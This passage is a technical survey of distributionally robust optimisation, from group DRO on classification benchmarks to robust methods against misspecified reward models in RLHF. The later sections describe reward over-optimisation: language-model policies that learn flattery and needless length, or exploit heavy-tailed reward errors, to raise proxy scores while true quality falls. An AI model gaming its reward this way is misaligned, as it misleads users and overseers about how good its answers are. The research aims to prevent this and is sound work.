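| Census incomes, by class | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Satellite images, by class | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Handwritten digits, by subclass | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |
| Letters, by subclass | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |

Ordinary DRO is never better than ERM in these rows. Allowing the adversary to change only the group shares lowers the worst-case error in three of them, but with a trade-off that is severe for the letters. The test used the same groups and radius as the training, so we cannot tell from it whether the groups match any shift that occurs in practice.

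### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the adversary choose any mixture of the groups. The expected loss of a mixture is an average of the group losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Group DRO therefore minimises

max_g E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ, ξ)]

where P_g is the distribution of group g. The learner needs group labels for the training data but not in deployment.

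The training algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a case and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by exp(step size × loss), then rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the loss of the case, multiplied by the weight of its group.

Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.2 and 2. With a step size of 0.1, one update changes the weights to about 0.46 and 0.54. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at every step, was unstable in some settings. Their algorithm takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, the excess worst-group loss of the averaged parameters shrinks at a rate of 1/√T after T steps.

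They tested it on tasks where a misleading feature usually goes with the label:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, and only 56 of the photographs show one on land.
- CelebA is the blond-hair task from the DORO experiments. Only 1,387 of its training photographs show blond men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first despite containing such a word.

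### Networks with no loss left to reweight

Reweighting has little effect on a network that fits every training case almost perfectly. If ERM produces such a network, the group DRO objective is already almost optimal, even if the network does badly on new cases from a rare group.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Standard" means training with the usual settings until the network fits the training data. The strong penalty is an ℓ2 penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data.

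| Data | Training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong ℓ2 penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
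| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does not help under standard training. Their results support this for CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. The gains were larger with strong regularisation, which on Waterbirds meant an ℓ2 penalty weight of 1 instead of the usual 0.0001. On MultiNLI, a stronger ℓ2 penalty did not help, and only early stopping worked.

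On Waterbirds and CelebA, regularisation without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy. A penalised network cannot fit every training example, and under ERM it has lower accuracy on the rare groups because they contribute little to the average loss. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7 per cent for ERM and 97.5 per cent for group DRO. In earlier sections, adding a penalty was another way of computing a worst case, but here the penalty and group DRO have different effects. The penalty prevents a perfect fit and narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, while group DRO determines how the remaining errors are distributed across groups.

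The gap can still differ between groups. On Waterbirds, with the strong penalty, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training cases in the group and C is a constant chosen on validation data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

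Using fixed group weights is a simpler alternative to group DRO. In a separate comparison with more tuning, sampling every group with equal probability gave worst-group accuracies of 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 per cent on CelebA, compared with 91.4 and 88.9 per cent for group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8 per cent, below both ERM (66.4) and group DRO (77.7). When the loss is convex, the group DRO solution is always a minimiser of the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights, but finding those weights means solving the DRO problem. Such weights may not exist when the loss is non-convex.

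### Why reweighting can lead to the same network

An interpolating model fits every training case exactly. In a linear model trained with squared loss, changing the weights on the training cases does not affect which interpolating model gradient descent finds. Each step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if training starts from zero, the parameters are always a combination of these inputs, whatever the weights. Only one such combination fits all the data exactly.

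Suppose the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) both have label 1. Many parameter vectors fit them, including (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), but gradient descent from zero converges to (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). With nine times as much weight on the second input, gradient descent fits that input faster but still converges to the same vector.

A penalty restores the influence of the weights. If the learner minimises the weighted sum of squared errors plus ‖θ‖², equal weights leave an error of 0.25 on each case. With nine times the weight on the second case, its error falls to 0.04 and the first case's error falls to 0.21.

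*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the analysis to weights that change during training, as in DRO. It assumes that the weights eventually settle close to positive limits. A proof for nonlinear models shows that, from then on, the training error shrinks at each step by at least a fixed proportion, which depends on the smallest limiting weight. The parameter changes shrink in the same way, so their total is bounded. In a very wide network, small parameter changes can be enough to fit the data, and the network then behaves almost like a linear model.

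The assumptions exclude several practical cases. Weights may keep oscillating, or fall to zero on easy examples, as they can under CVaR. Early stopping ends training before the limiting result applies, and a strong penalty prevents an exact fit. Ordinary networks also have finite width, which may explain why group DRO improved on ERM under standard training on Waterbirds.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels they predict

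These results concern the training method, but the benefit of DRO also depends on what changes in deployment. Suppose a lender predicts which borrowers will default. In the training data, 80 per cent of borrowers have steady incomes, and 10 per cent of them default. The other 20 per cent have irregular incomes, and 70 per cent of them default. The best rule predicts default only for borrowers with irregular incomes and is wrong for 14 per cent of all borrowers.

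If the share of irregular incomes rises to 80 per cent, the error rate rises to 26 per cent. This is a covariate shift, which changes the distribution of the inputs but not how they relate to the labels. The rule is still the best one, so the drop in accuracy is not evidence that the lender should have trained differently. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) gives a general formula for such changes in loss. With two groups and a fixed rule, the expected loss changes by the change in one group's share times the difference between the group losses. Here the error rate rises by 0.6 × 20 = 12 percentage points.

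A concept shift changes the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose the income shares stay the same, but the default rate among borrowers with irregular incomes falls to 40 per cent. The old rule now has an error rate of 20 per cent, while predicting that nobody will default has an error rate of 16 per cent. A ball with φ(t) = (t − 1)²/2 and radius 0.043 contains this shift. But by the theorem of Hu and colleagues, DRO applied to error rates still selects the old rule, because its training error is 14 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for predicting no defaults.

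### TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods, including chi-square DRO, CVaR and group DRO, on 15 classification tasks with real shifts, such as predicting diabetes for a different racial group or hospital readmission for patients admitted by a different route. The accuracy of well-tuned boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data, fell by between 1.25 points, when predicting incomes in other regions, and 34.5 points, when predicting students' answers at other schools.

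No method consistently beat boosted trees. Models that were more accurate on the original population also tended to be more accurate on the new one, with a correlation of 0.81. The robust methods narrowed the accuracy gap between the two populations mainly by doing worse on the original one.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the DRO objective, because the DRO methods trained simple neural networks instead of trees. Gardner and colleagues also chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the original population, which favours methods that aim for that accuracy. Group DRO used the training domains as groups, so it protected against new mixtures of those domains, but the test data came from other domains.

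Across tasks and models, the size of the gap correlated at about 0.7 with the change in label frequencies. It had no clear relation to the benchmark's measures of covariate or concept shift, though an exploratory analysis suggested that covariate shift might explain more of the remaining gap than concept shift. The correlation with label frequencies does not identify the cause, because covariate shift can itself change those frequencies. In the lending example, covariate shift alone raises the share of defaults from 22 to 58 per cent.

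### Group labels and model selection in 2026

Group DRO needs group labels for training and usually for choosing the final model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on image tasks with little data and very small minority groups in both the training and validation data. They ran the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool. The tool groups images by which parts influenced the classifier, but it performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

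Model selection was also unreliable because the validation data contained only five minority cases. A classifier whose true accuracy on this group is 60 per cent gets at least four of the five right about a third of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 80 per cent gets three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. A learner comparing dozens of settings can easily pick a poor one.

Methods based on explanations of the classifier's decisions generally did better than group DRO and another reweighting method. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered images to the training data to break the misleading correlation. Bender was lead author of the paper that introduced this method, so an independent replication would be useful. The study also applied group DRO to a classifier that had already learned the misleading feature, which is not the usual way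 to use it.

### Group DRO on pretrained models for tables

Recent results for tabular data are more favourable. Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many tables. Given a table of labelled cases, they predict a new case's label without further training. They do this by giving each labelled case an attention weight. In TabPFN, one such model, the predicted probability of a label is the total weight on cases with that label.

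Kim and colleagues train only 8,320 of TabPFN's parameters (0.016 per cent), which adjust these weights. They cluster the cases within each class using the model's internal representations and apply group DRO to the clusters, so they do not need true group labels. The model is given the labels of 70 per cent of the training cases and predicts the other 30 per cent, so it cannot bring the loss to zero by copying known labels.

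The table gives percentage accuracies. Each test group combines a label with a binary attribute, and the mean weights all groups equally. GEORGE, a method from 2020, also applies group DRO to clusters but does not start from a tabular foundation model.

| Method | Five data sets, mean | Five data sets, worst group | Incomes in another state, mean | Incomes in another state, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
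| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 72.9 | 46.0 | 78.2 | 64.3 |
| GEORGE | 72.7 | 62.9 | 73.6 | 62.9 |
| TabPFN | 73.8 | 47.9 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN, further training with ERM | 73.9 | 48.0 | 78.1 | 64.3 |
| TabPFN, group DRO on clusters | 79.3 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 68.3 |

The training objective accounts for most of the gain on the five data sets. When Kim and colleagues trained the same 8,320 parameters with ERM, worst-group accuracy was 47.3 per cent. Training the whole model gave 48.0 per cent with ERM and 69.0 per cent with group DRO, so the gain does not depend on training only a few parameters. Four other foundation models improved by 15 to 22 points.

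The mean in the table can rise while ordinary accuracy falls. Suppose 90 per cent of cases have the common label, and training raises accuracy on the rare label from 43 to 80 per cent but lowers it on the common one from 97 to 85. The mean over the two labels rises from 70 to 82.5 per cent, but ordinary accuracy falls from 91.6 to 84.5. Because the test groups depend on the label, part of the rise in the mean may come from predicting the rare label more often, which a different decision threshold could also achieve.

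Group DRO did not help in every setting. Worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0 to 70.9 per cent when the model was trained and tested in Massachusetts, and from 71.9 to 66.4 per cent when it was trained in Massachusetts and tested in Michigan.

Kim and colleagues also tested an ambiguity set that treats the two kinds of shift separately. The adversary can move the inputs within a W_∞ ball and change the relation between inputs and labels by mixing predictions based on different subsets of the training data. Worst-group accuracy was lower than with group DRO on the five data sets, at 69.3 per cent, but higher between states, at 71.9 per cent. A change in the relation between inputs and labels from one state to another could explain the difference, but the researchers did not measure this.

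## Misspecified reward models in language-model training

The classification experiments had known labels against which to count errors. Developers who train a language model to give helpful answers have no such list, so they learn the objective itself from people's judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually goes as follows:

1. Start from a reference policy π_ref, a language model that already follows instructions.
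2. Draw two responses to each of many prompts and ask people which they prefer.
3. Fit a reward model r̂, usually another neural network, that gives each response a score.
4. Adjust the policy π so that its responses receive high scores.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y to response y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the person prefers the one with the higher reward with a probability of about 73 per cent.

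The fitted reward r̂ is only a proxy for the true reward r because the comparisons are limited in number, people make biased judgements, and a single score averages over people who disagree. Step 4 makes these errors worse because it changes the responses, so the learner itself causes a distribution shift and the reward model has to score text unlike the text it was fitted on.

When a language model is trained against a misspecified reward model, the proxy score can keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. In a 2023 experiment, Gao and colleagues used a stronger reward model in place of human judgement. Its scores first rose and then fell as training pushed the proxy score up. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, mention flattery and needless length among the habits that over-optimised policies acquire.

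### Restraining the policy

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a single prompt, the learner solves

max_π { E_π[r̂] − λ × KL(π, π_ref) }

This has the same form as the adversary's problem in entropic risk, with scores in place of losses and λ in place of 1/η. The best policy π_λ therefore tilts the reference policy, multiplying the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r̂/λ).

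Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 99 per cent of the time and an odd answer 1 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 5 respectively. The best policy gives the odd answer with probability 0.03 at λ = 5, 0.11 at λ = 2 and 0.60 at λ = 1. These probabilities are the same whether the score of 5 is correct or an error.

Solving the formula for the reward gives r̂ = λ log(π_λ/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, therefore substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly. DPO has no separate reward model, but it learns from the same limited comparisons, and over-optimisation still occurs.

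### Doubting the reward

The penalty λ restrains the policy but takes every score at face value. A learner who doubts the score of a response can instead work with a distribution p over its possible rewards. One source for p is an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models that each score the response. Suppose an adversary may replace p with another distribution Q at a price of β per unit of KL(Q, p). By the entropic duality, with −r as the loss and η = 1/β, the lowest value that the adversary can reach, including the price, is the pessimistic reward

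−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

The adversary attains the pessimistic reward with the distribution Q_β, which multiplies p by a factor proportional to exp(−r/β). The learner replaces r̂ with this pessimistic reward and trains the policy as before.

KL now appears in two places with different meanings. KL(π, π_ref) compares two distributions over responses, and a large λ keeps the policy close to the reference. KL(Q, p) compares two distributions over the reward of one response, and a large β keeps the reward estimate close to the ensemble's average. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to λ to avoid tuning an extra coefficient, but they acknowledge that the two can differ. For example, someone may want a small λ so that the policy can move far from the reference, but a large β so that uncertainty about the rewards has only a small effect.

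Earlier work had combined ensemble scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or their mean minus a multiple of their variance. Hahami and colleagues show how all of these follow from the pessimistic reward. It tends to the mean as β grows and to the minimum as β falls to zero. For large β it is approximately

mean − variance/(2β)

and this is exact if p is a normal distribution.

Suppose eight members of an ensemble give a response a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 0.64.

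| β | Weight on the two low scores under Q_β | Pessimistic reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

At β = 1 the variance rule is not pessimistic enough, because it does not account for the skew towards low scores. At β = 0.1 it gives −2.6, which is lower than every member's score, so no reweighting of the ensemble could produce it. The choice of rule can change the policy. If all ten members give another response a score of 0.4, the disputed response ranks higher than it by mean reward, but lower by pessimistic reward once β is below about 1.9.

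Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, since skew is hard to estimate from a few scores. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a relative standard error of about 71 per cent for five members and normally distributed scores.

Uncertainty about the reward is also not enough to justify pessimism. A learner that only maximises expected reward should use the mean, 0.6, because expected reward is linear in the reward. Hahami and colleagues derive a further formula, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], by treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging over p. At β = 1 it gives 0.81, so disagreement within the ensemble raises the reward above the mean. The reason to lower the reward instead is over-optimisation, because training shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses, whose scores are the most likely to be too high.

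The most serious weakness of ensembles is that their members can share an error, because they often learn from the same comparisons and start from similar networks. If all ten members give a long and empty answer a score of 1 when it deserves −1, then the mean, the minimum and the pessimistic reward at every β are also 1. An adversary limited by KL divergence can only reweight the members' scores, just as it could only reweight observed cases in earlier sections. Hahami and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and co-authors that taking the minimum can do worse than taking the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

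### When a KL penalty is enough

Developers often hope that the penalty on the policy makes up for errors in the reward. The entropic duality, applied to the overestimate r̂ − r, shows when this hope is justified:

E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − λ × KL(π, π_ref) − λ log E_ref[exp((r̂ − r)/λ)]

Here E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses, so the last term does not depend on the policy. If this term is finite, a policy with a high penalised score must also have a high true reward. But the term is an entropic risk, so if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that its tail probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the term is infinite for every λ and the bound guarantees nothing.

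Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. When the true reward has a light tail, these policies have an expected true reward no better than the reference policy's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

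In their construction, the policy almost always copies the reference policy, but with probability 10/t it gives a response that scores above t. These responses contribute at least 10 to the expected score. The table gives the policy's divergence from the reference for two tails of the score distribution.

| t | KL, tail probability 1/t² | KL, tail probability exp(−t) | Chi-square, tail probability 1/t² |
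|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 9.7 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 10.0 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 | 100 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows, because the policy has to produce extreme responses less often and their rarity under the reference grows too slowly to offset this. With the exponential tail, the KL divergence of the same strategy stays at about 10. At t = 1,000,000, the policy differs from the reference in only one response in 100,000, so its true reward hardly changes.

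Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward of the best policy grows without limit as λ falls to zero. The weight exp(r̂/λ) is the product of a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. When the two are independent, the policy therefore tilts towards high true rewards as if there were no error. Under these assumptions, a weaker penalty never lowers the expected true reward of the best policy. Gao and colleagues observed a decline, so either the assumptions failed in their experiment or training did not find the best policy. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice.

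Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. The larger model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from a chat model but ambiguous on random text. The smaller model's scores on random text were roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for text with an extreme score. If 1 per cent of responses used the highest-scoring text they found, the average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35, so that text is useless for the construction above.

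The evidence therefore favours light tails for these two models, but it is limited. A sample of 16,000 gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and a light-tailed score does not strictly rule out a heavy-tailed error. The theorem also proves only that harmful policies exist. Kwa and colleagues consider it more likely that training would raise the score and the divergence together. A bounded reward rules out the extreme case, but it does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation.

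### Coverage and the chi-square penalty

A reward model can also mislead without heavy tails, simply because the comparisons include few examples of the responses that the policy comes to prefer. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty in this situation. They measure how well the data cover a policy by

C = E_π[π/π_ref]

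which equals 1 plus the chi-square divergence of π from π_ref. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality explains why C is the relevant quantity:

E_π[|r̂ − r|] ≤ √(C × E_ref[(r̂ − r)²])

More comparisons reduce the mean squared error under the reference policy, and C limits how much the new policy can magnify that error. If the root mean squared error is 0.1 and C is 4, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.2. The bound requires only that the error have a finite mean square, not a finite exponential average.

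A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference and a very large C. Suppose a policy puts half its probability on a response that the reference produces one time in a million. The KL divergence is 6.2 and C is 250,000. If the reference produces it one time in a trillion, KL only about doubles, to 13.1, while C rises to 250 billion. Similarly, in the table above, the chi-square divergence stays at 100 while KL vanishes.

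Replacing KL with half the chi-square divergence changes the best policy. As long as no probability reaches zero, the policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by

1 + (r̂ − average score under the reference)/λ

Under this penalty, the factor grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. With the ordinary and odd answers from before and λ = 1, the probability of the odd answer is 6 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under KL. If its score rises from 5 to 10, its probability rises to 11 per cent under this penalty and to more than 99 per cent under KL. A given λ is not equally strict under both penalties, but the difference in growth remains at any λ.

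Huang and colleagues turn this into a practical method, χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), by changing one line of DPO. They keep a KL term alongside the chi-square term because the rearrangement behind DPO fails with chi-square alone. With z = π/π_ref, the reward corresponds to λ(z + log z) instead of λ log z.

Under their guarantee, the number of comparisons χPO needs to do nearly as well as another policy depends on that policy's C. For methods without such pessimism, the number generally depends on the largest C among all candidate policies, including poor ones. The guarantee is weak if every good policy has a large C, and χPO may then stay close to the reference when moving away would have been better. The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this guarantee for general preferences.

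### Worst-case regret

A penalty on the policy does not correct the proxy reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that training still maximises a flawed score, only over a smaller set of policies. They note that some recent training methods work without a KL penalty. However, at least one of these methods uses rule-based rewards, so its success is weak evidence about training with learned rewards.

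They put the adversary's set around the reward itself. For one prompt with n possible responses, the reward is a list of n numbers, and the set is a Wasserstein ball around the fitted list. Expected reward depends only on the average list, so the ball reduces to all lists s for which the sum of |sᵢ − r̂ᵢ| is at most δ. The learner can then ask either of two questions. Standard DRO looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value:

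max_π { E_π[r̂] − δ × maxᵢ πᵢ }

Distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO) looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, which is the gap between its reward and that of the best policy for the same list s:

min_π { δ + maxᵢ(r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − E_π[r̂] }

Under DRO, the adversary lowers the reward of the response that the policy uses most, whereas under DRRO it raises the reward of a high-scoring response that the policy uses too rarely.

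Suppose three responses have scores of 1, 0.8 and 0. The table gives the probabilities that each method assigns to them.

| δ | DRO | DRRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.60, 0.40, 0 |
| 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.40, 0.13 |

At δ = 3, DRO gives every response the same probability regardless of score, because this is the best defence against an attack on the most common response. DRRO still gives higher-scoring responses more probability. In general, it sets a threshold, gives every response except the best a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, and gives the remaining probability to the best response. Increasing δ lowers the threshold, and the policy approaches uniform random choice only as δ becomes very large.

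Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO achieves at least as high a true reward as DRO if the proxy ranks all responses correctly. But always choosing the top-ranked response would then do at least as well as either method, so the theorem does not show that robustness helps. When the ranking is wrong, DRRO can do worse than DRO. If the true rewards in the example are −1, 0.8 and 0, the expected reward at δ = 3 is −0.15 for DRRO and −0.07 for DRO.

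Training uses only a few sampled responses to each prompt. The algorithm adds a bonus to their scores, and the bonus is largest for responses with a high score and a low probability relative to the rest of the sample. The budget δ grows with the policy's estimated KL divergence from its starting point, because the proxy is less reliable further away. The KL divergence only sets the budget and is not a penalty in the objective.

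The experiments used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and a proxy reward model with about 184 million. Wang and colleagues measured success with a "gold" reward, the score from a larger reward model that was not used to update the policy. No person judged the responses. The proxy and gold models gave the higher score to the same response in 85.7 per cent of pairs.

The table gives each method's highest gold reward during training, measured as the improvement over the initial policy and averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms with no explicit safeguard against reward errors. PPO limits the size of each update, and GRPO also scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

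| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| DRRO, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| DRRO, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

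Standard DRO did worse than using no protection, which fits the prediction that it is too cautious. The simpler version of DRRO beat DRO but not GRPO, so full DRRO's advantage over GRPO depends on sharing the bonus and adapting the budget. The ensembles may have scored poorly because they consisted of five small reward models built on different networks from the single proxy.

The experiment has several limitations. Wang and colleagues used the gold model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings, and reaching the peak gold reward requires knowing when to stop training. A developer with only the proxy could do neither. No run included a KL penalty, so the benchmark does not compare DRRO with the most common safeguard. The gold model may also share errors with the proxy, particularly since the proxy was trained on 20,000 pairs that the gold model had labelled.

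The benefit also depends on the quality of the proxy. With a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 per cent of pairs, all the methods performed similarly. With a proxy that agreed on only 73.6 per cent, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more.

### When other people have other preferences

A reward model can accurately reflect the preferences of the annotators who supplied the comparisons but not those of the language model's users. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, the fitted reward favours the short one. If only 30 per cent of users share that preference, training steers the language model towards answers that most users do not prefer, however many comparisons the annotators supply.

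Robust preference optimisation applies DRO to the comparisons. Each case consists of a prompt, its two responses and the recorded preference, and the learner minimises the worst expected DPO loss over a ball of distributions around the data. Researchers have done this with Wasserstein and KL balls. When the data include group labels, others have instead minimised the loss on the worst group, as group DRO does in classification.

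Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, replace the DPO loss with a squared error. They start from REBEL, an algorithm that draws two responses from the current policy and updates the policy so that the difference between the responses' log-probability ratios (new policy to old) matches the difference between their rewards divided by a constant. Making this regression robust leads to familiar tools: a gradient penalty for a Wasserstein ball, exponential weights for a KL ball, and a search over one number for a chi-square ball.

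The squared error also makes the statistical analysis easier. Earlier theory for robust DPO bounded the squared error of the d fitted parameters by a term of order √(d/n). Sahu and Wells prove a bound of order d/n for their methods and show that the same argument improves the older ones. With 100 parameters and 10,000 comparisons, these terms are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. The faster rate matches that of ordinary RLHF in favourable conditions. The proofs assume rewards that are linear in known features, policies of a matching form, and data that cover all those features. The rate describes how quickly the parameter estimates improve with more data and does not guarantee that the ball contains the preferences of future users.

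Sahu and Wells report better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods on preference mixtures that were absent from training. But the regression target is still the supplied reward, so if a KL or chi-square adversary changes only how often each case occurs, an answer that the reward model overrates remains overrated at every radius.

Robust preference optimisation also gives more weight to mislabelled comparisons, as DRO does with other outliers. Bukharin and co-authors instead treat wrong labels as rare errors and estimate them together with the reward, penalising the sum of their absolute values. This resembles the derivation of Huber's loss in which outlying data points are moved and each move is penalised in proportion to its distance.

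### Reweighting parts of a response

A response to a mathematical problem may contain many routine steps and one decisive mistake. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) therefore lets the adversary reweight parts of responses. Its method, DRTO, cuts each response at tokens (words or parts of words) to which the model gave a probability below 5 per cent, making at most eight parts of at least 16 tokens each. It computes the average training loss of each part and takes the worst case over weights in a small KL or chi-square ball around equal weights for the responses.

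The KL version uses the exact entropic formula, and the chi-square version uses the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The baseline, reinforced token optimisation (RTO), is a form of PPO that rewards individual tokens.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two 8-billion-parameter models, one trained on mathematics and the other on programming. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example solutions without a reward.

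| Test | SFT | RTO | DRTO, chi-square | DRTO, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 61.4 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |
| GSM in Spanish | 63.6 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 17.4 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 18.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24.8 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 26.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 69.4 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
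| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.5 | 37.8 | 40.0 | 40.5 |

The chi-square version beats RTO on every test, but each figure comes from a single training run. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the gain of 4.4 points is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The GPQA scores are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On MBPP and LiveCodeBench, SFT does about as well as DRTO, so the gains there mostly recover what RTO lost.

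Cutting responses into parts helped the chi-square version of DRTO more than the KL version. When the adversary could reweight only whole responses, both versions scored 18.6 per cent on MATH-500. The parts therefore account for most of the chi-square version's gain but add only 0.2 points to the KL version's score. When Jin and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on new problems of the same kind, the two versions of DRTO scored 79.8 and 80.1 per cent, against 80.2 for RTO. One would expect no improvement there from a method that protects against shifts. Training took only 16 to 17 per cent longer.

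DRTO does not address errors in the reward. A part of a response has a high loss when its reward signal is lower than expected, and the adversary gives that signal more influence. If the signal is wrong, DRTO amplifies the error. The PPO loss is also used to compute updates and does not measure how good a response is, so its worst case does not bound accuracy in deployment.
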